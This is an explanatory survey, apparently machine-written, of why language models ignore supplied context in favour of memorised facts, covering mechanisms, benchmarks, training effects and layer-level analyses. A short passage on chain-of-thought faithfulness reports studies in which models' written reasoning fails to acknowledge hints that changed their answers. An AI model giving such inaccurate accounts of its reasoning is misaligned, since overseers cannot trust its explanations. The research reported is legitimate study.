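# Why language models fail to rely on supplied context, and how layer-level methods can improve faithfulness

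## What context-faithfulness is and how a model turns a prompt into an answer

Context-faithfulness is the degree to which a language model's answer reflects the text supplied in its prompt, whether or not that text is true. This text, called the context, might be a retrieved web page, a contract or a paragraph from an encyclopedia. The model can also draw on its parametric knowledge, or memory, which is whatever training stored in its weights. Usually the two sources agree, and nobody can tell which one produced the answer. When they support different answers, the disagreement is called a knowledge conflict. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) formalised this notion in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*.

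*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the failure in which the context indicates "Google" but the model answers "Apple". Suppose, for illustration, that the passage says Google makes a certain phone and the prompt ends with "The company that makes this phone is".

Such failures matter mainly because of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents relevant to a question and the model answers with those documents in its prompt. Retrieving the right document doesn't help if the model answers from memory anyway. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced the term for a system with a replaceable index of Wikipedia. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li et al.,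 2026) calls RAG the default way to supply knowledge that a model's weights lack, such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

### Faithfulness, accuracy and stated reasoning

Faithfulness to the context and factual accuracy are different properties, so an answer can have one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. Asked where the games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document. (Following the context is not always desirable, so a user might not want the answer "Mars".) Researchers can check faithfulness using only the prompt and the answer, without the outside source of facts they would need to check accuracy. They can therefore test it with passages they have deliberately falsified.

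*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires a faithful model to draw its answer from the passage, not merely match it, and to decline to answer when the passage does not contain the answer. For example, if the passage contains only the fact that Bill Gates was born in Seattle, the model should reply that it doesn't know whether he founded Microsoft. The first requirement is hard to test. If the passage gives the answer "Google" and the model would have said "Google" without it, the output is the same whether or not the model used the passage, so no score computed from the output can separate the two cases.

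"Faithfulness" has another meaning in research on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before answering, where it describes the explanation. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a 2020 definition, under which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions and measured how often the written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. A model can show either kind of faithfulness without the other. It might take "Google" from the passage but write that it remembered the answer, in which case the answer is context-faithful but the explanation is inaccurate. It might also answer "Apple" and correctly report that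 it ignored the passage, in which case only the explanation is faithful.

### From prompt to next word

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the GPT, Gemini and Claude models as decoder-only transformers, though OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its recent models. These networks predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the whole computation. The explanation below covers only the part relevant to "Google" and "Apple".

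The model first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a learned vector for each. In the largest version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each vector has 1,600 numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector at each token position. The vector at a position after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_l$. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position, which in the example is the word "is". "Google" appears earlier in the passage, so it has to influence the vector at "is" to affect the prediction.

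Attention heads make that possible. At each position a head compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from every position up to and including its own, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. At position $i$ the head then writes

$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $w_{i,j}$ is the weight on it, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and in what form. A head at "is" that puts most of its weight on "Google" will write mostly information about Google.

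The other half of a layer, the feed-forward layer, transforms each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the hidden state and adds a fixed vector in proportion to the response. Ferrando and colleagues describe the common comparison with a key-value memory, in which the pattern is the key and the added vector is the stored value. For example, a neuron that responds to text about phones might add a vector that favours "Apple". This is one reason researchers think feed-forward layers hold many of a model's facts.

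*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states explicitly that only attention reads from other positions, so everything the passage contributes to the last position must arrive through attention. A fact that the model recalls at an earlier position, such as at the name of the phone, also needs attention to reach the end of the prompt. We therefore can't simply assign context to attention and memory to feed-forward layers.

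Each layer adds what its two parts produce to what was already there:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $a_l$ is the combined output of the attention heads and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward layer, which takes the state after the attention output has been added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After all $L$ layers it is $h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(a_l + m_l)$, the starting vector plus every later contribution. Layers can only add to this sum, so if layer 20 adds a vector that favours "Google", later layers can't delete it and can only cancel it with an opposing vector or outweigh it with larger ones.

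The equation leaves out normalisation, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also does for brevity. Modern models rescale the hidden state before each attention block, each feed-forward layer and the final output. LayerNorm, the older procedure, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned weights. RMSNorm, which Meta's Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both remove the vector's overall size, so a hidden state and the same hidden state multiplied by five are almost the same after rescaling. But only the next component receives the rescaled copy. The residual stream keeps its size, which matters a good deal for any method that multiplies a hidden state.

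At the end the model normalises $h_L$ one last time and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary entry. The result is a list of scores, the logits $v$, and a softmax converts them to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

Under greedy decoding, the simplest way to generate text, the model outputs the most probable token, appends it to the prompt and starts again.

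Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so if we treat the last normalisation as a fixed scale, each component's contribution to a logit adds up. Suppose, for example, that the right answer is "Google", that everything written up to layer 26 puts its logit 2 ahead of the logit for "Apple", and that the remaining layers contribute 3 in favour of "Apple". If those were the only two words in the vocabulary, the state after layer 26 would give "Google" a probability of 88%, but the final output would give "Apple" 73%. The model gives the wrong answer even though the earlier support for "Google" is still part of the sum.

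### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The logit lens is a way to look for such reversals. It applies the final normalisation and the output matrix to an intermediate hidden state, as if that layer were the last:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{Norm}(h_l)\, W_U$$

The technique dates from 2020. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in its first application, to GPT-2, the decoded predictions moved more or less steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. They move less steadily in the example from Yuan and colleagues, where "Google" has the highest probability at the 26th layer but not at the final one. To track such changes over many prompts, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, compute at each layer the log-probability of the answer in the context minus that of the memorised answer, and average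 the difference. In the example, this difference would be positive at layer 26 and negative at the final layer.

*PatchLens* (2026) notes that the lens shows information present in a hidden state, which the model may not output and its later layers may not use. Later layers may also rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. The lens therefore does not quite justify the claim that the model had the right answer and then lost it.

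Logit-lens readings can also be unreliable, as *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) notes, because intermediate layers may encode information in different directions of the vector space from those the output matrix is fitted to decode. The tuned-lens paper found that the logit lens systematically gives some vocabulary items more probability than the final layer does. This bias could in principle contribute to a reading of "Google" at layer 26.

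The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned translation at each layer, $h_l A_l + b_l$, trained to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final output. This helps in predicting what the model will output. It seems less clearly useful when the final output may have dropped something, because the translation is trained to match that same output.

### Test sets and scores

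Yuan and colleagues evaluate on five sets of questions, each with a supporting passage.

CounterFact consists of facts in the form subject, relation, object, with several phrasings of each. A typical prompt contains a statement that Danielle Darrieux is a native French speaker, followed by a question about her mother tongue. Despite the dataset's name, Yuan and colleagues' CounterFact passages are true, because the researchers don't use the false versions of facts that the dataset also includes.

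Natural Questions (NQ) collects real queries to Google's search engine, with a Wikipedia passage and a short answer for each. NQ-Swap is a falsified version, built with a method from Longpre and colleagues that replaces the answer throughout the passage with another entity of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, so the faithful answer to the question of whom it fought is "Taiwan". The replacement is automatic and sometimes clumsy. Longpre and colleagues had people check a sample of such substitutions. The graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals, and reached the intended answer for 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. Even a perfectly faithful model would therefore probably score below 100% on a set like this.

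SQuAD contains questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. StrategyQA contains true-or-false questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that take several unstated steps to answer. Its metric is accuracy.

For the other four sets, the main score is exact match (EM), the percentage of answers that equal the reference answer, usually after removing punctuation and articles such as "the". F1 gives partial credit by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced). If the reference is "Google" and the model writes "Google Inc.", EM is 0, precision is 1/2, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67.

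Exact match (EM) is strict enough to distort comparisons. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on falsified NQ passages and found the substituted answer somewhere in 59.0% of its replies, but only 6.2% of replies matched it exactly. With a better prompt, the two figures rose to 79.1% and 48.6%. EM rose by 42 points while the share of replies containing the substituted answer rose by 20, so a good part of the EM gain came from shorter replies. An intervention inside the network could also raise EM by shortening replies, and EM alone would not reveal this.

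The memorisation ratio of Longpre and colleagues measures behaviour under conflict more directly. It is defined as $M_R = p_o/(p_o + p_s)$, where $p_o$ is the share of replies with the original answer and $p_s$ the share with the substituted one. The ratio excludes replies that contain neither answer. For GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt, it was 32.1/(32.1 + 59.0), or 35.2%.

### Unknown facts and contradicted ones

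Suppose someone removes the passage and asks again who makes the phone. If the model answers "Apple" every time, however the question is phrased, it has a stored answer that the passage contradicts. This is a knowledge conflict. If its answers vary between "Apple", "Samsung" and "Nokia", then "Apple" was a guess. The fact is unknown to the model, so there is no stored answer for the passage to contradict.

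Papers often don't separate the two cases. In their main text, Yuan and colleagues say they split CounterFact into "known" and "unknown" by whether the passage is consistent with the model's parametric knowledge. According to their appendix, they actually asked each question without its passage and labeled it unknown if the model got it wrong. The unknown subset therefore mixes firm answers such as "Apple" with guesses. An improvement on that subset might come from overriding memory, or just from reading the passage better where the model had no relevant memory. In the known subset, passage and memory agree, so a correct answer does not show that the model used the passage.

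The swap in NQ-Swap guarantees that the passage disagrees with the reference answer, but the passage may not disagree with anything a particular model has stored. To address this problem, Zhou and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly with no passage. Longpre and colleagues keep those it answers correctly with the original passage, which is a weaker filter because the model could pass it just by reading. Yuan and colleagues describe NQ-Swap as made up entirely of conflicts but report no such filter for it.

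A model can appear faithful to its context because it has no memorised answer that conflicts with it. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements, each followed by a question about the same fact. When the question was who wrote a book, some of the smaller models almost never returned the memorised answer. But without the false statement, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models (an open family from the research group EleutherAI) named the right author 0% of the time, so they had no memorised answer to return. On capitals and official languages, models of 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of the facts unaided, so there the false statements did compete with memorised answers.

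## Which questions, passages and training make models ignore their context

A model may follow its context on one question and ignore it on the next. To find out why, researchers can change the question, the passage or the training and count how often the answer comes from memory. They can do this without examining the network's internals.

### The strength of the memorised answer

Passages are least effective against answers that a model gives consistently. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, turned this consistency into a score. They had ChatGPT write seven paraphrases of each question, put them to a model without any passage, and grouped the answers that agreed. If $n$ is the number of paraphrases and $N(c_i)$ is the number of answers in group $c_i$, the memory strength of question $Q$ is

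$$S(Q) = \sum_i \frac{N(c_i)}{n} \log \frac{N(c_i)}{n}$$

The score is 0 when all seven answers agree and about −1.95 when all seven differ. A model that answers "Apple" six times and "Samsung" once scores −0.41. Li and colleagues set the threshold for high memory strength at −0.25, so with seven paraphrases, a model meets it only when all seven answers agree.

They then created conflicts for each model separately, starting from the model's own answer. For example, if the model said that season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has 23 episodes, they replaced 23 with a false number, such as 15. They discarded the question if the replacement appeared among the seven earlier answers. ChatGPT wrote the evidence by restating the false answer in one sentence, and the model chose between its memorised answer, the answer in the evidence and "uncertain". This avoids two weaknesses of NQ-Swap,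 because every conflict involves an answer the model actually gave and the evidence is so short that a model can hardly miss its content.

Li and colleagues tested six models on 1,000 to 1,200 questions from NQ and just over 900 from PopQA, a set that includes many obscure subjects. For every model, the share of memorised answers rose with memory strength on both sets. GPT-4, whose memory was stronger on NQ, kept its memorised answer on 50.0% of the NQ questions but only 13.3% of the PopQA ones.

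Memory strength is less useful for comparing models. Llama 3.2 3B had the weakest memory of the six but the second-highest share of memorised answers on NQ, 26.4%. Claude 3.5 had a strong memory but chose the memorised answer only 2.0% of the time. It chose "uncertain" 41.6% of the time, so it chose the answer supported by the evidence on only 56.4% of the questions. A score that counts only memorised answers would make it look far more faithful than it was.

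The experiment also doesn't isolate memory strength as a cause. Questions that a model answers consistently tend to be about well-known facts, and a false sentence about a well-known fact is less plausible. Separating memory strength from plausibility would require strengthening a model's memory of a fact while keeping the fact and the evidence the same.

How often a subject appears in ordinary text is a cruder indicator. Fouilhé and colleagues used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" to compare countries with common and rare names. In 17 of their 31 models, the memorised answer was clearly more frequent for countries with common names. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such relationship. One possible explanation is that the Qwen3 models, which trained on 36 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion for Pythia, may have firmly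 memorised facts about even the rare countries. Another is that word counts from general text are a poor guide to what was in Qwen3's training data.

### How the passage and the question are worded

Li and colleagues also varied the evidence while leaving the false answer unchanged. The table gives the percentage of NQ questions on which each model still chose its memorised answer.

| Evidence | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 3.2 3B | Claude 3.5 |
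|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct sentence | 50.0 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| The same sentence three times | 17.3 | 22.1 | 11.8 | 0.3 |
| The sentence and two paraphrases | 11.3 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 0.3 |
| Three sentences with added detail | 39.9 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 3.7 |

The last row uses a slightly smaller set of questions, on which GPT-4's rate for one direct sentence was 48.8%. Adding detail, such as the title and date of a season's first episode, helped GPT-4 much less than restating the answer did. Li and colleagues emphasise the advantage of paraphrasing, which is clear for ChatGPT because plain repetition had no effect. For GPT-4, though, repeating the sentence word for word accounts for most of the improvement, and paraphrasing adds another six points.

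Fouilhé and colleagues found an even stronger effect of repetition in the Pythia models. When they stated the false capital twice instead of once, every size of Pythia preferred it in 85% to 97% of cases. When they replaced the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim, all 31 models gave the answer from the context more often. The median gain was 19 percentage points, but gains ranged from 1 to 57, so fluent, detailed evidence generally helps but may barely affect a particular model.

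Some of this apparent faithfulness may be little more than copying. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", which should have stopped a model from favouring London if it took the negation into account. The change made little difference to the smallest, 160-million-parameter Pythia model, but it reduced the 12-billion-parameter version's preference for the city in the prompt by 42 points.

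The wording of the question can matter more than anything in the passage. Given the same false statement each time, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in the question-and-answer format above. It gave it 71% of the time when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is", and 95% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Part of this difference is arguably reasonable, because "of course" usually introduces common knowledge, and a text that begins with a blatant error might well go on to correct it. But a test that used only one of these formats could suggest either that Qwen3-14B always follows its context or that it hardly ever does.

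### Distracting sentences and the position of the evidence

Retrieved documents usually contain a lot of text that doesn't answer the question. To test its effect, Fouilhé and colleagues inserted filler between the false statement and the question. The filler was either prose about plant cells or a list of true statements about the capitals of other countries, which look like the relevant sentence but don't bear on the question.

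The lists of capitals made nearly all the Pythia models less likely to answer from the context, and longer lists had a larger effect. In Pythia 2.8B, 128 tokens of biology prose raised the share of answers from the context from 29% to 93%. But the same prose lowered the share in models from other families, by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the base version of Ministral-3 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Whether irrelevant text helps or harms therefore depends on the model, at least in prompts this artificial. Text that resembles the evidence seems more reliably harmful, though the detailed results for it cover only Pythia.

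The position of the evidence relative to the filler also matters. With 512 tokens of other capitals, Pythia 1.4B preferred the answer from the context 29.6% of the time when the false statement opened the prompt, but 7.8% when it stood in the middle of the list. Earlier work on long prompts found a similar weakness for information in the middle. Putting the statement right before the question did not always work best. With 128 tokens of biology prose, Pythia 2.8B followed the statement 92.5% of the time when it came before the prose and 40.7% when it came after, right before the question.

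In those tests only one sentence addressed the question. When several passages address a question and disagree, a model can ignore part of its context without using its memory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,781 such cases and tested seven models on them. In about half of the cases, every passage was legitimate and the model had to write a balanced summary, for example of opposing views on whether social media companies should verify their users' identities.

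To measure how much each passage contributed to a summary, Yang and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the average log-probability per token that a small separate model, Llama 3.2 1B, assigns to the summary when it sees only the passages in the set $S$. With two passages, the contribution of the first is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

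Passage 1's contribution is the average of how much more predictable it makes the summary on its own and when added to passage 2. With more than two passages, the average covers every combination of the others. The researchers set negative contributions to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

All seven models favoured the first passage. For Llama 3.1 8B, it received 69.0% of the credit when the passages described different people or things with the same name. These cases averaged about three passages, so an equal share would have been roughly 34%. The first passage received 38.4% when the passages differed in their level of detail and 35.0% when they expressed opposing views, where equal shares would have been around 19% and 22%. Shuffling the passages put random content first but didn't remove the advantage, which points to position as the cause.

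The exact percentages are less certain than the direction, because Llama 3.2 1B may have a position preference of its own. But when Yang and colleagues checked two of the tested models directly, removing the passage with the most credit lowered the probability each model assigned to its own summary much more than removing the passage with the least credit. Larger models were not consistently more balanced.

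### Instruction tuning

A language model first learns only to continue text. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Many of these examples include a document, so this training should teach the model to use its context.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that instruction tuning at first makes models follow their context more, but that this gain partly reverses as tuning continues. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on common instruction datasets and tested them repeatedly during training with prompts that contradicted what the models had memorized. Some prompts contained falsified biographies of real people, some contained passages about invented world events, and others asked for a famous saying with the wrong ending, such as "heavy" after "Absence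 makes the heart grow". As Llama 2 trained on the TULU dataset, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%.

Average scores on standard benchmarks kept rising long after the decline began. These benchmarks included SQuAD, whose passages are true, so a developer who monitored only such tests would have missed the decline. Overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, is an unlikely explanation, because the decline often began well before the model had seen the whole dataset once.

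Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by removing examples from Alpaca, another instruction dataset. When they removed the roughly 5% that mention countries or their capitals, Llama 2 still came to rely less on passages with false capitals, so it was not simply memorising the facts in the test. Its reliance also declined when they kept only the examples with a context, around 30% of the total. But the decline almost vanished when they removed the 25% of examples whose responses the model could already predict best without the context. The same filter prevented a decline when they trained on SQuAD.

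The harmful training examples are those in which the context is redundant. Goyal and colleagues give an example with the context "Emmy loved playing violin in free time" and the question of which instrument Emmy played. The model has to read the context to answer. They contrast this with the same example about Einstein, where the model may already know the answer.

Their explanation of why such examples do harm only later in training uses a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head. The input has three tokens, the context, the subject and the relation, for example "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The scores for the next token are

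$$v = w_c u_c + w_s u_s + w_r u_r$$

where $u_c$, $u_s$ and $u_r$ are the scores that the three tokens contribute, and $w_c$, $w_s$ and $w_r$ are the attention weights on them, which add up to 1. In the main result, training changes only the weights.

With the usual training objective, each example pushes up the score of its correct answer in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose $p$ starts at 10% for the Emmy example and 60% for the Einstein example. The pushes are then 0.9 and 0.4, so examples like Emmy's dominate, and they increase the weight on the context. Later the probabilities might be 95% and 85%, which makes the pushes 0.05 and 0.15, so examples like Einstein's dominate. For these the subject predicts the answer better than the context does, so the model can improve further by moving weight from the context back to the subject.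 If a later passage says that Einstein played the trumpet, the low weight on the context makes the model more likely to answer "violin".

The proof covers only two training steps of this very small model, under simplifying assumptions about the data. In Llama 2, attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning, but Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in its answers. The filtering experiments are better evidence, since they changed the training data and produced the predicted result in a full-sized model.

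Training a model on passages that contradict its memory may not make it more faithful in general. Goyal and colleagues enlarged Alpaca by 10% with falsified NQ passages. The model trained on this data followed falsified biographies more often, but it did no better on the altered sayings, and its SQuAD accuracy fell from 76% to 62%. It seems to have learned to follow only one kind of falsified passage.

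Models may also learn to discount text because it comes from the user. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that context-dependent examples are rare in all three instruction datasets it examined, and argues that models trained on such data learn to give the user's words less weight. In its tests, the loss of context-awareness appeared when prompts were put into the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's replies.

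Newer models don't all follow the pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave memorised answers 20.9 points more often than their base versions, while the tuned versions of Qwen3 gave them 12.7 points less often than theirs. The training recipe evidently matters, but the researchers didn't control either company's recipe. They also gave every model plain text without a chat template, so their comparison would miss any loss that the template causes.

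### Methods that improve factual recall

Developers can also make a model less faithful to its context by trying to make it more truthful. Several methods adjust the model's hidden states or output probabilities during generation, without changing its weights, so that its output more accurately reflects the facts it learned in training. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five of these methods on prompts that contained false facts in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*

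In one prompt, the creator of the wrestling programme *WWE Velocity* is Stan Lee and the official language of the United States is German. The model must name the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. To reach the faithful answer, German, it has to combine the supplied facts with others from memory. With three worked examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 68.5% of such questions correctly. TruthX, a method that shifts hidden states towards a region associated with truthful answers, reduced accuracy to 26.7%. The other three methods tested on that model reduced it to between 50% and 52%.

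The drop with TruthX is 61% of the original accuracy. The paper's introduction gives a drop of up to 60.3% and its abstract gives 69.7%, while the accuracies in its results table imply 59% to 68%, depending on the wording of the prompt. TruthX did make the model more truthful, as intended. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it raised the share of questions on which the model preferred the best answer from 37.6% to 54.2%. DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, lowered that share to 32.9%, so it made the model less truthful by this measure as well as less faithful.

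To check whether these methods had only damaged the model's ability to reason through several steps, Bi and colleagues repeated the test with a procedure that splits each question into single steps. TruthX still cut accuracy from 54.5% to 22.6%. They also compared the probabilities of the words that distinguish the supplied fact from the memorised one. Every method made the supplied fact's words less probable and the memorised fact's words more probable, and with TruthX the memorised words became the more probable of the two. This is consistent with the methods strengthening memory at the expense of the context, although the experiments cover only two sizes of Llama 2.

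### How often recent models fail

Published failure rates for recent models range from about 1% to more than 50%, largely because the tests measure different things. None covers a flagship model released in the second half of 2026.

On 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced results for 15 models, including scores on an updated test called FACTS Grounding v2. The test gives a model a long document and a request, and other models judge whether the response fulfils the request and is fully supported by the document. One unsupported claim is enough to fail a long response, and an unhelpful response fails even if everything in it is supported. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and Grok 4 54.7%.

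Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower on this test than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 13 points higher on the suite's test of recall from memory. This resembles the trade-off Bi and colleagues found. However, this is only one pair of models, and they presumably differ in many other ways.

The benchmark *GRACE* (June 2026) uses a finer measure, counting the individual reasoning steps that are unfaithful to the context. The average rate was 23.8% for three open-weight models with 27 to 35 billion parameters and 43.7% for five with 7 to 14 billion. It was 30.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 58.1% for the older GPT-4o mini. Many of these errors were claims that went beyond what the context justified, so the rates don't show how often memory overrode the text.

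Contradictory passages remain difficult for large models. Yang and colleagues published tests of this in September 2026. When some passages contained misinformation, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 61.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.6%. When the contradiction came from faulty reasoning in one of the passages, no model reached 45%. A wrong answer may still agree with one of the passages, in which case the model followed its context but chose the wrong passage.

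The rates are much lower when a model receives the right passages and nothing contradicts them. *MAM-AI* (June 2026) tested a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, checking 2,989 answers per model and prompt against the passages supplied. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model made unsupported claims in 0.97% to 3.71% of its answers, depending on the prompt. Gemma 4, a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on the user's device, did about as well, while the older Gemma 3n had roughly twice Gemma 4's rate. Medical guidance probably agrees with most of what these models learned in training, so they could do well on this test without having to give up a memorised answer.

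## What happens inside the model when context and memory compete

According to a common account, a model that ignores its context goes wrong in the late layers. In the phone example, the early layers mostly give each position information from nearby words. In the middle layers, attention heads at the last position copy information about "Google" from the passage, and "Google" becomes the leading candidate. Later, feed-forward layers respond to the mention of the phone by adding vectors that favour "Apple". If these vectors outweigh the support for "Google", the model answers "Apple".

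### Answers that lead and then lose

In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) call this parametric suppression. To see how common it is, they used the logit lens to track the reference answer's rank across layers in 500 conflict cases from the NQ training set. In 282 cases (56%), the reference answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. It dropped from first place in the intermediate layers in 154 of these cases and at the last layer in the other 128.

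These counts show that answers often lose a lead, but not what displaced them. In one example, the model is asked how many episodes are in season 5 of *Curse of Oak Island*. The reference answer, 111, leads in the middle layers, but the model outputs 5. It may have copied that number from the question rather than recalled it from memory. The counts also can't show whether attention or feed-forward layers caused the change, since the lens reads the whole hidden state. Ma and colleagues hypothesize that the feed-forward layers are responsible, because earlier research found that these layers store facts.

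The criterion is also easy to meet, because the answer in a 32-layer model has 31 chances to rank first before the final output. If a word from the passage had a 2% chance of ranking first at each of those layers, and the chances were independent, it would rank first at least once in 47% of cases. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but ranking first at a single layer is weak evidence that the model had settled on an answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some changes in rank may be legitimate steps in the model's reasoning. The logit lens's bias towards some words could also account for some of the 128 reversals at the last layer. It would help to know how often the memorised answer ranks first and is then overtaken.

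A lead for either the context's answer or the memorised answer probably means the least in the early layers. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts about capitals and found that, in every model family they tested, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

### Deleting the answer from the passage

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *LFD*, looked for the layers that depend on the supplied document, without examining which word each layer favours. They ran the 32-layer Llama 2 7B on NQ questions, first with a document containing the answer and then with the answer deleted from it, and compared the two runs using two measures.

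SimHidden is the cosine similarity between the outputs of a feed-forward layer at the last position of the prompt, with and without the answer:

$$\text{SimHidden}_l = \frac{m_l \cdot \hat m_l}{\lVert m_l\rVert\,\lVert \hat m_l\rVert}$$

Here $m_l$ is the output for the original prompt and $\hat m_l$ is the output after the deletion. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, so a low value means the deletion changed the output's direction a lot.

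DiffAttn measures how much a layer's attention from the last position changes when attention to the answer text is blocked. Blocking leaves the relative weights on all other tokens unchanged. For each head, Sun and colleagues computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the original and altered weights, then averaged it over the heads in the layer.

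In layers 1 to 14, the deletion made little difference. In layers 15 to 26, SimHidden fell steadily and DiffAttn rose to a peak at layer 21. In layers 27 to 32, SimHidden recovered by up to 0.1, and DiffAttn was up to about 0.06 below its peak. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers retrieve information from the passage and the last layers rely more on memory.

The evidence for the middle layers is fairly good, but the evidence for the last ones is weaker. If $a$ is the share of a head's attention that falls on the answer text, the way DiffAttn is defined makes the divergence for that head a function of $a$ alone:

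$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a\ln 2 + (1-a)\ln\frac{2(1-a)}{2-a} + \ln\frac{2}{2-a}\right]$$

This is about 0.04 when $a$ is 10% and 0.22 when $a$ is 50%. DiffAttn therefore measures how much the last position attends to the answer in the passage. Attention might decline after layer 21 because the model has already copied the relevant information, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the late layers may be processing information captured earlier.

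The recovery in SimHidden has another possible explanation. NQ documents are genuine, so they often agree with what the model remembers. If the model already knows who wrote *Hamlet*, its last layers will favour "Shakespeare" whether or not the document contains the name, and their outputs will become more alike. The model would then be using its memory without overriding the document.

### Removing feed-forward layers

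To find out how a layer affects the answer, researchers have to change the layer and see whether the answer changes. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, did this in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Their prompts gave a false capital for a country whose real capital the model knew, such as Rome for France, and then asked for the country's capital. They set the feed-forward outputs to zero in about five neighbouring layers at a time. This greatly changed the probability of the model's original answer when done in the early layers but had little or no effect in the late layers, which is the opposite of what the common account predicts.

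Attention at the last position did matter in the middle and late layers. To see what information it carried, Jin and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely. But blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less likely, so the memorised answer was also reaching the last position through attention. They propose that early feed-forward layers add facts about France to its representation, and that later heads then extract either the memorised capital or the one in the context.

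When prompts contained two statements, one true and one false, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking attention to different parts of these prompts suggested that the model was now copying "Paris" from the true statement instead of recalling it from "France".

The knockout result doesn't rule out late suppression. If twenty late feed-forward layers each added slight support for "Paris", removing five would have little effect. GPT-2 XL is also an old model, and newer ones may work differently. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2025 study as causal evidence for the common account. In that study, some attention heads failed to retain information from the passage, and feed-forward layers overwrote it with memorised knowledge.

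### When the context prevents recall

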